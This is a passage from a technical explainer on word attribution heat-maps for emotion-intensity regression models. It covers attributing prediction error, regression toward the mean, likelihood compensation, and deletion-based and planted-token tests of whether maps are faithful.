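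One way around the theorem for integrated gradients and Shapley values is to use the true score, 0.91, as the reference value. If the baseline inputs are texts that the model scores at 0.91, the attributions add up to −0.35, which is exactly the model's error. The map then shows what separates this tweet from texts that the model scores as very fearful. It may well colour "terrify" as lowering the score, because those texts contain words that raise the model's score more. This is useful, but the comparison still relies on the model's scores for the baseline texts, and those scores may be what is wrong.

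### Dividing up the squared error

A more common reply to the theorem is to explain the model's error instead of its output. The proofs above don't cover this, because the squared error, (f − y)², is not f minus a constant. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which classifies explanation methods by what they remove and what they explain, includes SHAP and LossSHAP. Both use Shapley values, but SHAP divides up the prediction and LossSHAP divides up the prediction loss, a measure of error.

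For an additive model with one baseline input, one can work out what this gives. Write φ for a word's ordinary attribution and b for the base value. If the words already in the text have brought the score to s, adding the word changes the squared error by

(s + φ − y)² − (s − y)² = φ × (2s + φ − 2y).

The Shapley value averages this over all orders of arrival. Each other word arrives earlier in half of the orders, so s is on average b plus half of the other words' attributions. Then 2s + φ averages 2b plus all the attributions, which is b + f, and

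word's share of the error = φ × [(b − y) + (f − y)].

The bracket contains nothing about the word, so every word's attribution gets multiplied by the same number. For the invented scores above, the results at three possible true scores are:

| True score | Bracket | "terrify" | "possibilities" | Squared error of base value | Squared error of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | +0.16 | +0.0128 | −0.0032 | 0.0025 | 0.0121 |
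| 0.56 | −0.06 | −0.0048 | +0.0012 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| 0.91 | −0.76 | −0.0608 | +0.0152 | 0.1681 | 0.1225 |

"Terrify" always has four times the share of "possibilities", as in the ordinary map. Dividing the shares by the largest in the tweet, as Senarath and Thayasivam did with their attributions, reproduces the ordinary map for all three rows, with the two colours swapped when the bracket is negative.

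At a true score of 0.91, the negative share of "terrify" means that the word reduced the error. It moved the score in the right direction, but by too little. The only word that increased the error is "possibilities", and without it the model would still return just 0.58, which is 0.33 too low. Most of the error was present before the model processed any words, because the base value of 0.50 is 0.41 below the true score.

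The error map can be blank even when the prediction is bad. Suppose the base value is 0.50, the prediction is 0.90 and the true score is 0.70. The base value is 0.20 too low and the prediction is 0.20 too high, so the bracket is −0.20 + 0.20 = 0 and no word gets a share of the error.

So for an additive model, the only thing squaring adds to the pattern of colours is whether the words together moved the prediction closer to the true score or further from it. The base value, the prediction and the true score show this without a map.

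### What changes when words interact

DeepLIFT's rescale rule keeps the proportions even for a network in which words interact. If the squared error is the last step of the network and there is a single baseline input, the rule multiplies everything below that step by the change in error divided by the change in output:

[(f − y)² − (b − y)²] / (f − b) = (b − y) + (f − y).

This is the same bracket as before. Deep SHAP, as Chen and colleagues define it, averages over many baseline inputs, each with its own base value and therefore its own bracket. Suppose the prediction is 0.60 and the true score is 0.90. Against one baseline text, with a base value of 0.40, word A gets +0.20 and word B gets 0. Against another, with a base value of 0.80, A gets 0 and B gets −0.20. The ordinary attributions average +0.10 for A and −0.10 for B, so they are equal in size. The brackets are −0.80 and −0.40, so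 the shares of the error average −0.08 for A and +0.04 for B. A now ranks above B in size only because the two base values were wrong by different amounts.

Exact Shapley values can change more than that. The joy regressor from earlier returns 0.50 for an empty text, 0.45 for "not", 0.80 for "happy" and 0.30 for "not happy". If the true score of "not happy" is 0.50, the prediction is 0.20 too low.

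| Order of arrival | Change in squared error from "not" | Change in squared error from "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "happy" | +0.0025 | +0.0375 |
| "happy", then "not" | −0.0500 | +0.0900 |
| Average | −0.0238 | +0.0638 |

The ordinary Shapley values were −0.275 for "not" and +0.075 for "happy". Multiplying them by the bracket, −0.20, would have implied that "not" caused the error and "happy" slightly reduced it. The exact calculation reverses both signs and gives "happy" the larger share.

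This map does contain new information, but the information is strange. "Happy" is assigned most of the error because the model scores "happy" alone at 0.80, far from 0.50, the true score of "not happy". Annotators might well have given "happy" 0.80 too, in which case the model was right about it. The method compares the scores of fragments with the true score of a different text and counts the gaps as errors. For Shapley values of an ordinary prediction, the fragments only have to be texts that the model can score sensibly. Here they would also need to have the same true score as the whole tweet, but an intensity score is supposed to change when words are removed.

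### Where error attributions do help

The best results for this approach come from looking at many predictions together. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a model that predicted how long patients would spend in an operating room. The data covered 147,000 procedures over four years. The researchers trained the model on the first year and treated the other three as if the model were in daily use. Two thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's average squared error did not reveal the swap, but the part of the error attributed to the input "room 6" jumped when it happened.

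The same plots also revealed two problems that nobody had introduced deliberately. A spike in the share of the error attributed to general anaesthesia was traced to a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records. The input for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, at first reduced the error but gradually began to increase it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long procedures for the condition took.

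Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that predicts deaths, recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms for part of the test data. The ordinary attributions for weight kept roughly their usual shape, while the error attributions showed the mistake among people who had died. They didn't clearly show it among survivors, because the model treated higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights made its correct predictions more confident.

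They also measured the average error after removing inputs. It fell when they removed inputs with positive error attributions, but never when they chose inputs by ordinary attributions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the error attributions use the true outcome, and in an additive model the sign of the bracket would be enough to show which inputs to remove.

Averaging works because the accidents of single cases cancel out. Suppose an additive anger model with a base value of 0.40 subtracts 0.15 for "lol" in every tweet. Over 200 tweets that contain the word, the predictions average 0.35 and the true scores 0.45. The average error share of "lol" is then

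−0.15 × [(0.40 − 0.45) + (0.35 − 0.45)] = +0.0225.

If the average error (annotated score minus predicted score) on tweets containing "lol" is positive, the model probably subtracts too much for that word. This may happen in practice. *Seernet at EmoInt-2017* (2017), a report on an entry in the 2017 competition, attributes a bad prediction for an angry tweet to "lol", which people mostly use in a positive sense. One tweet isn't enough to tell whether the weight of "lol" is wrong in general or only in that case. The developer needs many annotated tweets with the same word, and most words in a set of a few thousand tweets are rare.

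### Errors that belong to no word

Even an ideal regressor would underestimate most of the tweets with very high true scores. Suppose a model always returns the average true score of all the texts that look the same to it, which is the best it can do if the aim is a small squared error. Its residuals are then unrelated to its predictions, so the covariance of predictions and true scores equals the variance of the predictions. It follows that

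slope of prediction on true score = variance of predictions / variance of true scores = r²,

where r is the Pearson correlation. On average, a prediction moves only r² as far from the mean as the true score does. (If the relation isn't a straight line, this describes the best-fitting line.) Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the same slope for ordinary least-squares regression.

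At r = 0.71, r² is about one half. With a mean of 0.50, tweets with a true score of 0.90 get predictions near 0.70 on average, and those with a true score of 0.10 get predictions near 0.30. Tweets that the model scores at 0.70 do have an average true score of 0.70, so the model is not biased in the usual sense. The shortfall appears when someone selects tweets by their true score, and a list of the most underestimated tweets comes close to doing that.

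Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe this as hedging. Their models estimate household wealth from satellite images. If an image suggests a wealth score of 80, but the model was trained on one such case and thousands near 70, the safer prediction is closer to 70. They warn that the problem remains even when the fit is good, and researchers in their field report r² values close to 0.80.

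Senarath and Thayasivam trained their network on squared error, and its correlation for fear was 0.67, so r² is 0.45. If the mean is 0.50 and the network behaves like the ideal model, a tweet with a true score of 0.911 should get about 0.69. Of the total miss of 0.35, about 0.23 would then be ordinary shrinkage and only 0.12 would be particular to "the possibilities terrify me". This is a rough estimate, but it suggests asking why the tweet scored below the average prediction for held-out tweets with similar true scores, which the developer can look up, rather than why it didn't score 0.91. Shrinkage could also explain part of the other seven bad predictions, since those tweets all have true scores of 0.696 or more.

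Pettersson and colleagues also test a simple correction, which fits the line prediction = k × true score + m on held-out data and then replaces each prediction with (prediction − m) / k. With k = 0.5 and m = 0.25, a prediction of 0.70 becomes 0.90, and the 0.56 for the fear tweet becomes 0.62. The correction doubles every attribution in the heat-map but doesn't change the pattern of colours, which again shows that the shrinkage can't be attributed to any particular word.

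The correction is meant for comparing groups, such as villages with and without an aid programme, and it makes individual predictions worse. If r² is one half, it doubles the mean squared error of the ideal model, and the corrected model is no better than one that returns 0.50 for every tweet. Lee and Chen's alternative fits a linear model with the slope required to be 1. It has the smallest squared error that this requirement allows, but plain least squares has a smaller one on the same training data. It may be better to keep the shrinkage in an emotion regressor that has to rank single tweets.

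Would more training data help? Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, argues that it often would not. Ting works in astronomy, where models estimate the properties of stars from noisy measurements of their light. For a linear model with one input, noise in that input multiplies the slope by

1 / (1 + (noise / true spread)²).

If the noise is a tenth of the true spread, the slope shrinks by one per cent. If the two are equal, the slope halves, however many examples the model has seen. In Ting's simulations this happened even with perfectly accurate labels and equally many examples at every level, so a shortage of extreme cases can't be the only cause. Words are arguably noisy measurements of this kind, since one person writes "terrified" about an exam and another about a burglar. Adding more tweets won't make the word a more exact measure.

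Ting finds that annotation noise doesn't shrink the slope that a model learns. But it does affect which tweets look like errors. The split-half figures for the 2017 data are consistent with a fair amount of noise, so suppose that it makes up 15 per cent of the variance in the annotated scores. A model that knew the noise-free intensity would then give tweets annotated at 0.90 an average score of only 0.84, because noise raised some of the annotated scores. The model's predictions for those tweets would look too low even though they were right.

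Some errors occur because the model lacks knowledge that people bring to a text. The Seernet report mentions tweets whose deeper emotion people can understand with a little context, but which the system missed. For example, someone who reads "third time this week, thanks a lot" will guess at a late train or a noisy neighbour and recognise the anger. A heat-map can only colour the words in the text, so it might show "thanks" lowering the anger score, but it can't show that the model lacks the everyday knowledge needed to make that guess.

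### Likelihood compensation

Idé and Abe propose a method that does depend on the true score. Instead of dividing up a number, it looks for the smallest plausible change to the input that would have made the observed outcome likely. They call it likelihood compensation. If x is the list of input numbers and δ the list of changes to them, the method minimizes

(y − f(x + δ))² / 2σ² + (λ/2) × Σ δᵢ² + ν × Σ |δᵢ|.

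The first part is small when the model's output for the changed input is close to the true value. σ is the typical size of the model's error, which one can estimate from held-out cases similar to this one. The other two parts are penalties. The λ penalty keeps the changes small, and the ν penalty sets most of them to exactly zero. Each nonzero δᵢ is the score of its input, in that input's unit, and its sign is the direction the input would have had to move. If the error is small compared with σ, all the changes stay at zero, so the method gives no explanation for errors that are probably noise.

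On the wavy function, only likelihood compensation separated the two test points. On Boston house prices, it gave the number of rooms a negative score for one badly predicted district, meaning that the district had more rooms than its low price would suggest. LIME gave the number of rooms a positive score, which only reflects that more rooms usually mean a higher price. On Californian house prices, likelihood compensation singled out a median income that was too low for the value of the houses. It did not flag an unusually large household size, which has little to do with the price.

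Likelihood compensation is also faster than computing Shapley values. For one Boston district, Idé and colleagues needed about an hour on a laptop for Shapley values and a few seconds for likelihood compensation. The three largest Shapley scores varied by 35 per cent when the researchers resampled the data.

The most convincing case is an office building in India, where a commercial model predicted hourly electricity use from 12 weather and time inputs. One Thursday in October, the prediction was badly wrong. Likelihood compensation pointed to the time of day and to the "Saturday" and "Sunday" inputs, as if the day had been part of a weekend. It was a national holiday, but the model had no full calendar of holidays, so the method could only point to the closest inputs available. LIME showed little except the usual weekly pattern. The building professionals appreciated the finding, but this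 is one success in one building, and the researchers work at IBM, which has turned the method into a product.

Idé and Abe compared the scores from likelihood compensation with those from deviation-agnostic methods on the five worst outliers in each of three datasets. For the Californian houses, likelihood compensation and LIME selected the same top quarter of inputs every time, and their rankings by size had a correlation of 0.93. For the other two datasets, the top quarters overlapped by 80 and 90 per cent. So likelihood compensation mostly selects the same inputs and adds a direction that depends on the prediction error. In an additive model with only the λ penalty, this holds exactly, since each change is proportional to the input's slope times the residual.

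### Why this is hard to do with words

Both papers assume inputs that are real numbers, and neither tests the method on text. Word counts can't take every real value, which causes a problem for the fear tweet. Suppose the invented model's score is 0.50 + 0.08 × "terrify" − 0.02 × "possibilities", where each word's input is 1 when it is present. With a very small λ and no other penalty, the changes that bring the score to 0.91 are about +4.12 for "terrify" and −1.03 for "possibilities". The tweet would have to contain "terrify" about five times and "possibilities" a negative number of times, which is impossible.

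One could change the words' embeddings instead, since those are real numbers. But the result would usually lie between the embeddings of actual words, so a reader couldn't tell what it meant. A large network might also reach 0.91 after a tiny shift in some direction that has nothing to do with fear. Idé and Abe point out that their formula resembles the one for adversarial training, in which developers search for small input changes that cause a model to make errors. Their own search looks for a change that moves the prediction towards the correct value, but that change may not make sense as language.

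The office building example suggests that an impossible change can still be a good hint. A Thursday can't be partly a Saturday, but the hint still helped identify the holiday. For a tweet, "more of 'terrify'" is a much poorer hint, because it only repeats that the score was too low and that "terrify" is the word that raises it.

### Editing the sentence

With text, it is easier to write real alternatives and run the model on them. Here are some invented predictions for the fear tweet:

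| Text | Prediction |
|---|---|
| the possibilities terrify me | 0.56 |
| the possibilities worry me | 0.54 |
| the possibilities really terrify me | 0.58 |
| i am terrified of the possibilities | 0.85 |

The last text means almost the same as the first, so annotators would presumably score it about as high, and the model's score is close to that. The model also treats "terrify" much like "worry". These results suggest that it has learned what "terrified" means but not "terrify", perhaps because the verb is rare in its training data. A developer can check this by counting how often the verb appears there, and fix it by adding examples. The heat-map of the original tweet gives "terrify" +0.08, which is consistent with this explanation and with many others.

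Whether an edit can reveal a mistake depends on whether it keeps the text's meaning. Changing the tweet to "The possibilities terrify me, i can't stop shaking" might bring the prediction to 0.91. The edit would then be a readable form of likelihood compensation, because it shows a change that produces that score. But annotators would probably rate the new tweet as more fearful too, so the higher prediction doesn't reveal a mistake. A large change in the prediction after a paraphrase does, because the true score should hardly move. Even then, it is worth collecting a few new annotations, since small differences in wording can change how intense a text seems.

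Paraphrases can also suggest that the problem isn't the wording. If ten rewordings of the tweet all score between 0.53 and 0.60, no single word is likely to be at fault. The model may score this kind of fear too low however people express it, or it may predict a middling score because similar texts in the training data had very different true scores. The tweet's 0.91 rating may also be too high by chance, which asking more annotators would help check.

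## How can one test whether the highlighted words drive the prediction?

If "furious" is deep red on a heat-map, the score should change a lot without it. The simplest test is to delete the top-ranked words, run the model again and see how far the score moves. For a regressor f, the two usual measures are

comprehensiveness = |f(text) − f(text without the top-ranked words)|

sufficiency = |f(text) − f(top-ranked words alone)|.

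A good map has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone are enough to reproduce the score. The tester decides how many words count as top-ranked, often a fraction such as 20 per cent, and averages the results over many texts.

The additive regressor that scored "still furious lol" at 0.70 has a base value of 0.40 and attributions of +0.10 for "still", +0.35 for "furious" and −0.15 for "lol". Deleting "furious" lowers the score to 0.35, so a map that ranks it first has a comprehensiveness of 0.35. "Furious" alone scores 0.75, which differs from the full text's score by 0.05, so the map's sufficiency is 0.05. A map that ranked "still" first would have a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.20, both worse. Deleting one of the three words at random would change the score by 0.20 on average, and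 a useful map has to beat that figure.

### Words that cancel each other

Both measures come from work on classifiers, where f is the probability of the predicted class. Deleting words that favour a class should lower its probability, so only a fall supports the map. A regressor has no predicted class, and deleting an important word can raise or lower its score.

In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) present a library for testing attribution methods on tabular data. For regression, they rank inputs by the absolute value of their attributions and measure the absolute change in the output, as in the formulas above. One of their models predicts diamond prices from nine inputs. When they removed the inputs one by one, from the most positive attribution to the most negative, sufficiency changed noticeably for the inputs at both ends of the ranking but hardly at all for those in the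 middle. Ranking by absolute value puts all the influential inputs first.

Strong words can cancel each other out. Suppose an additive anger regressor with a base value of 0.50 reads "furious but grateful today". "Furious" adds 0.20, "grateful" subtracts 0.20, "today" adds 0.05 and "but" adds nothing, so the predicted score is 0.55.

| Deleted words | Score | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.55 | |
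| furious | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| furious, grateful | 0.55 | 0 |
| furious, today | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A correct map ranks "furious" and "grateful" first and gets a comprehensiveness of zero for the pair. A map that wrongly ranks "today" above "grateful" gets 0.25. Aghababaei and colleagues write that comprehensiveness naturally increases with the fraction of words removed, but here removing "grateful" after "furious" lowers it from 0.20 to 0.

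It is safer to delete red words and blue words in separate runs when testing an emotion regressor. Deleting a red word such as "furious" should lower the score, and deleting a blue word such as "grateful" should raise it. This also tests whether each colour shows the correct direction of effect, which absolute changes in the score ignore.

### Deletion tests on BERTAgent

Aghababaei and colleagues ran deletion tests on BERTAgent, a model that scores agency in text. These are probably the closest thing to a test of emotion heat-maps, because BERTAgent is also a text regressor. They compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and sequential integrated gradients. GradientSHAP averages slopes at random points between the text and sampled baseline inputs. Sequential integrated gradients follows a path from the mask token to one word while all the other words stay fixed, then repeats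 this for the next word.

They used the same texts as for their comparison of baselines, in four sets: tweets about COVID-19, film-review sentences, sentences from women's stories about verbal aggression, and the very short tweets from the 2018 emotion competition. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP did worst on both measures in all four sets. The sequential method improved on ordinary integrated gradients only in comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens. It was also very slow:

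| Method | Seconds per short tweet |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.047 |
| Integrated gradients, 300 steps | 0.454 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 4.655 |

At these speeds, making maps for all 7,097 tweets in the 2017 dataset would take about 54 minutes with integrated gradients and five with DeepLIFT. That difference is too small to justify accepting worse maps.

The result matters for the 2020 maps of good and bad predictions because Senarath and Thayasivam made them with Deep SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions. If DeepLIFT ranks words poorly, Deep SHAP may too, but nobody has shown this for their network. Aghababaei and colleagues did not test Deep SHAP, and averaging over many background texts could help. BERTAgent is a transformer, whereas the 2020 network combined an LSTM with a convolutional network. DeepLIFT has rules for sums and for nonlinear functions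 of a single input, but both networks also multiply quantities that depend on the words. The rules therefore fit neither network perfectly, and it is hard to say in which one the errors are larger.

Integrated gradients also had a small advantage in the comparison. The researchers chose its baseline based partly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the same texts, but ran DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP in their reference versions. The choice of baseline had only a weak effect on the two measures, so this advantage probably doesn't explain the gap.

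The diamond prices point the same way. With outputs scaled to the range from 0 to 1, Sithakoul and colleagues report the following for a neural network:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.110 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.105 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.101 | 0.078 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.086 | 0.098 |
| Plain gradients | 0.077 | 0.110 |

Across their roughly 50 datasets, Shapley values estimated from random orders ranked first for neural networks in over 59 per cent of cases on each of four faithfulness measures, including these two. The BERTAgent comparison left this method out. It is practical for tweets, since 25 random orders of a 20-word tweet take about 500 predictions, and it is worth including in any future comparison.

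### Texts with holes in them

One test is to delete a highlighted word and see whether the score changes. Deleting "terrify" from "the possibilities terrify me" leaves "the possibilities me", so a change in the score may come from the loss of the fear word or from the broken sentence. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to replacing words with zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks, because the change in the output may reflect how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs rather than what the word contributed.

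Suppose a regressor returns about 0.50 for any text it can't make sense of. Whichever words one deletes, a tweet that scored 0.90 then drops by about 0.40, so every map of it looks excellent, while a tweet that scored 0.52 hardly moves, so every map of it looks useless. Deleting random words as a control would reveal the problem in both cases, because it would change the score as much as deleting the highlighted ones, but it wouldn't fix the test.

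Retraining a model on texts with words deleted can make such texts familiar to it. ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the top-ranked words from every training and test text, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much worse it predicts. If the attribution method found the important words, the new model should do much worse than one trained after random deletions. Sarpong and Commey count ROAR among the standard ways of evaluating attributions.

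ROAR tests a newly trained model instead of the original one. Suppose the original regressor relied on "furious" and ignored the hashtag "#fuming", which often accompanied it. Once "furious" is deleted, the new model can learn to use the hashtag and predict almost as well, even though the map was right about the original. The gaps left by deleted words can also reveal information. If a method always removes the strongest emotion word, a gap after "I am so" suggests that there was one. ROAR therefore reveals more about where the dataset holds information than about how one model used it. It also requires training a new model for every method and every fraction of deleted words.

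Training with masks keeps to one model and makes texts with hidden words ordinary inputs. Madsen and colleagues build this into their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the attributions predict the effect of a change to the input to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the developer trained the model on inputs with that kind of change, or explicitly regularised it for them.

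An ordinary emotion regressor fails the validity condition whenever a word is deleted, however good its maps are. That may be too strict. Replacing "furious" with padding in the additive model lowers the score by exactly the word's attribution, so the attribution correctly describes what the model computes even if its training data contained no padding. The two views differ on whether a map should describe the model's formula or its behaviour on plausible texts. A user who wants to know how the score would change if the tweet were written differently needs the latter. Madsen and colleagues designed Steerling-8B to meet the definition, but developers of existing regressors would at least have to fine-tune them again. The test would then apply to the fine-tuned model, which may weigh words differently from the original.

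A tester can also replace words instead of deleting them. A language model can suggest words that fit the gap, and the tester averages the regressor's scores over several suggestions. This keeps the texts fluent and requires no retraining. In Sarpong and Commey's terms, it estimates a conditional value, the expected output given the remaining words. When words depend on each other, this value differs from the result of swapping in unrelated words.

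Replacing a highlighted word with others that fit the context can make it seem unimportant if the surrounding words imply the same emotion, as they nearly always do in a tweet. In "so furious I could scream", the suggested replacements for "furious" might be "angry", "mad" and "livid". The score would hardly change, which would suggest that "furious" didn't matter. More accurately, "furious" adds little to what the rest of the tweet already implies. Deletion and fluent replacement measure different things, and a large gap between their results is useful to know about.

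How the tester removes words can also favour some attribution methods. One method scores each word by replacing it with padding and measuring how much the prediction changes. If the test also replaces single words with padding, this method predicts the results perfectly because the test repeats its calculation. It loses this advantage if the tester instead substitutes words that keep the sentence fluent. Comparing methods is fairer with more than one kind of removal.

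### Tests with a known answer

Bastings and colleagues show four maps of one film-review sentence for the same BERT classifier. One gradient method gives "Eastwood" the highest score, integrated gradients gives it a middling score, and LIME and gradient times input give it the lowest. Nobody knows which map is right for real text, so Bastings and colleagues planted words whose importance they knew.

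1. They took a dataset of labelled texts and added altered copies of some of them, which made it 20 per cent larger. Each copy contained one or two artificial tokens that occur nowhere else, and the tokens alone determined its label.
2. They trained one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
3. They tested both models on new texts in which the tokens determined every label. The model that had seen the tokens should be right almost every time, and the other should be at chance.
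4. They computed maps for the model that had learned the tokens and checked how highly each method ranked them.

The third step makes the test convincing. In nine combinations of dataset and type of token, the LSTM and BERT models that had learned the tokens were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the models that hadn't, and only the tokens could have made the difference. Training on the tokens lowered accuracy on the original test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

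The simplest planted cue was a single token. In a harder version, the token affected the label only if another particular token was also in the text. In the hardest, two tokens were always present, and their order determined the label. The two harder cues are closer to real language, where "happy" means something different after "not". The researchers also scattered single tokens from these pairs among the original texts, without changing the labels, so that the models wouldn't treat a token's presence as a sign of an altered text.

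They scored each method by precision and rank. If a cue has two tokens and a map ranks them first and fifth, only one of the top two tokens is correct, so the precision is 1/2. The rank is 5, because both tokens appear within the top five but not the top four. Some of the most popular settings did badly even with simple cues, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. So a developer can't rely on a method's reputation or on results for a different kind of network.

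All three datasets were for classification, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, but the idea carries over to intensity. One could insert an artificial token into copies of tweets with a true score below 0.80 and add 0.20 to the copies' true scores. After training, inserting the token into a new tweet should raise the prediction by about 0.20, which is easy to confirm. A faithful map should then show the token in red with an attribution near +0.20, so the test covers the sign and size of the score as well as its rank. This would be harder than the original test, in which the tokens decided the label completely. Most words in real tweets have modest effects, and a method that can find a decisive token may not be able to measure them.

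An easier check, which needs no planted words, is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output backwards, and compute the map again. A model with random weights has learned nothing about anger, so if its map of "still furious lol" looks like the old one, the colours can't have come from what the trained model learned. Sarpong and Commey list failures of such sanity checks among the common problems with attribution methods.

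For a regressor, the comparison between the original and randomised models' maps should cover both the ranking of words by the size of their scores and the signs of those scores. Random weights in the last layer may turn red words blue without changing which words have the deepest colours, and a reader could easily mistake this for a completely new map. A randomised model may also barely react to any word, but dividing each map by its largest score hides this. For methods that draw random samples, such as LIME, the two models' maps have to differ by more than the maps from two runs on the original model.

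Passing this check is weak evidence that the highlighted words drive the prediction. It shows that the map depends on the model's weights, but a map with every colour reversed would depend on them too.

### Does a map get the direction right?

Most deletion tests ignore direction, and a recent experiment suggests that it should be tested separately. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features inside the language model GPT-2 Small rather than words. They obtained these features with a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activity in one layer of a model as thousands of features, most of them zero for any given text.

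One study trained two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, to recognise positive film-review sentences from features inside GPT-2, and used SHAP to identify which features the classifiers relied on. It then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP value and the size of its effect was 0.256 for the linear classifier and 0.279 for the neural network. The correlations for direction were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither differed reliably from zero.

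The result for direction is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems. For the linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activity in the sentence and its average activity in the background set. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged this over 2,000 sentences drawn from the same reviews as the background, so the differences largely cancel and the sign of what remains is mostly chance. The classifier's plain weights, which don't have this problem, predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.410. SHAP values for single sentences did somewhat better than the averages, but their correlations among active features were still weak (0.144 and 0.094).

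SHAP explained the small classifiers, but the researchers measured the effects in GPT-2, so an attribution can be exactly right about a classifier and still fail to predict what GPT-2 does. Testing a word heat-map of an emotion regressor avoids this problem as long as the tester deletes words from that same regressor's input.

For the neural classifier, the rankings by SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more than any of them correlated with the measured effects. These methods share assumptions, so they can share errors. Even if two heat-maps of a tweet both show "lol" in dark blue, someone still has to delete the word and check that the score rises.

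They also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they had added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one about 79 per cent of the time. When they had deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the figure was 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Someone testing a heat-map may find the effect of a missing word hard to locate even when the output clearly changes.

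### When the tests disagree

A map can pass one test and fail another. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third criterion, infidelity, can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others.

Suppose an anger regressor returns 0.40 for a blank text, adds 0.35 if the text contains "furious", "livid" or both, and adds 0.05 for "today". The text "furious livid today" scores 0.80, and either "furious" or "livid" is redundant. One explanation of the score highlights "furious" and another highlights "today".

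| Highlighted word | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| furious | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| today | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Both scores are correct, although they favor different words. "Today" scores better on comprehensiveness because "livid" makes up for the loss of "furious", but "furious" scores far better on sufficiency.

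Infidelity tests the word scores themselves. It is the average, over many edits, of

(sum of the deleted words' attributions − actual fall in the score)².

Infidelity measures the error in a heat-map's predictions of how edits change the score, so lower is better. The result depends on which edits the tester includes. Leaving one word out gives "furious", "livid" and "today" scores of 0, 0 and +0.05, while Shapley values give +0.175, +0.175 and +0.05. If the edits delete one word at a time, the leave-one-out scores have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of about 0.02. If the only edit deletes all three words, the model's score falls by 0.40. The Shapley values predict this fall exactly, while the leave-one-out scores predict a fall of only 0.05.

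Such conflicts also occur with real regressors. In the diamond test by Sithakoul and colleagues, plain gradients scored worst of the six methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency but best on infidelity. The infidelity scores on that dataset differed little, ranging from 0.098 to 0.107, but across all their datasets plain gradients ranked first on infidelity in 45 per cent of cases for neural networks.

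Shanklin and colleagues argue against looking for a single correct criterion of faithfulness. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but highlighting a word could mean that the prediction depends on the word, that the word is enough to support the prediction, or that changing the word would move the score by a certain amount. Each criterion tests one of these claims. Which claim matters depends on how the explanation will be used, as they illustrate with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected loan applicants.

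This argument is persuasive for heat-maps, but a researcher may run several tests and then choose the claim that fits the best result. The caption should therefore state the claim before anyone runs the test. If readers will use the map to reword tweets, the tester should delete or replace single words and compare the actual changes in the prediction with the printed scores. If the map is meant to explain the whole distance from the base value, the tester should also try larger deletions. Shanklin and colleagues add that, for a regressor, criteria based on signed changes also require deciding which direction counts in the explanation's favour. Testing red and blue words separately makes that decision explicit.

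### Are the maps of wrong predictions less faithful?

All the tests so far average over good and bad predictions. A developer who studies errors needs to know whether the maps are as faithful for a tweet with a residual of +0.35 as for one with a residual of +0.01. The usual attribution methods don't use the true score, so an error can't directly affect the word scores. Maps could still be less faithful where errors are large. For example, a model may make large errors on unusual tweets, and its predictions for those tweets may depend on complicated interactions between words that single word scores describe badly.

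No published study appears to have split the results of such a test by residual, the difference between the true and predicted scores, for emotion intensity or any other text regression. Sithakoul and colleagues excluded regression datasets on which R², the share of variance that a model explains, was below 0.3, and left the influence of model quality to future work.

The nearest evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked pieces of the image and words of the question by attribution, then removed them in up to 20 steps by blurring the pieces and replacing the words with padding. It tracked the probability the model gave its original response, scaled to 1 for the full input and 0 when everything was removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve. A low score means that the probability fell early, as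 it should if the ranking is faithful.

They wanted to show that VTRACE, their new method, beats seven others on right and wrong answers alike, and it does. Their tables also allow a comparison between right and wrong answers for the same method. These are average deletion scores over three benchmarks for the model Qwen3-VL-8B:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Image only, VTRACE | 0.333 | 0.398 |
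| Image only, best other method | 0.377 | 0.424 |
| Image and question, VTRACE | 0.171 | 0.176 |
| Image and question, best other method | 0.209 | 0.200 |

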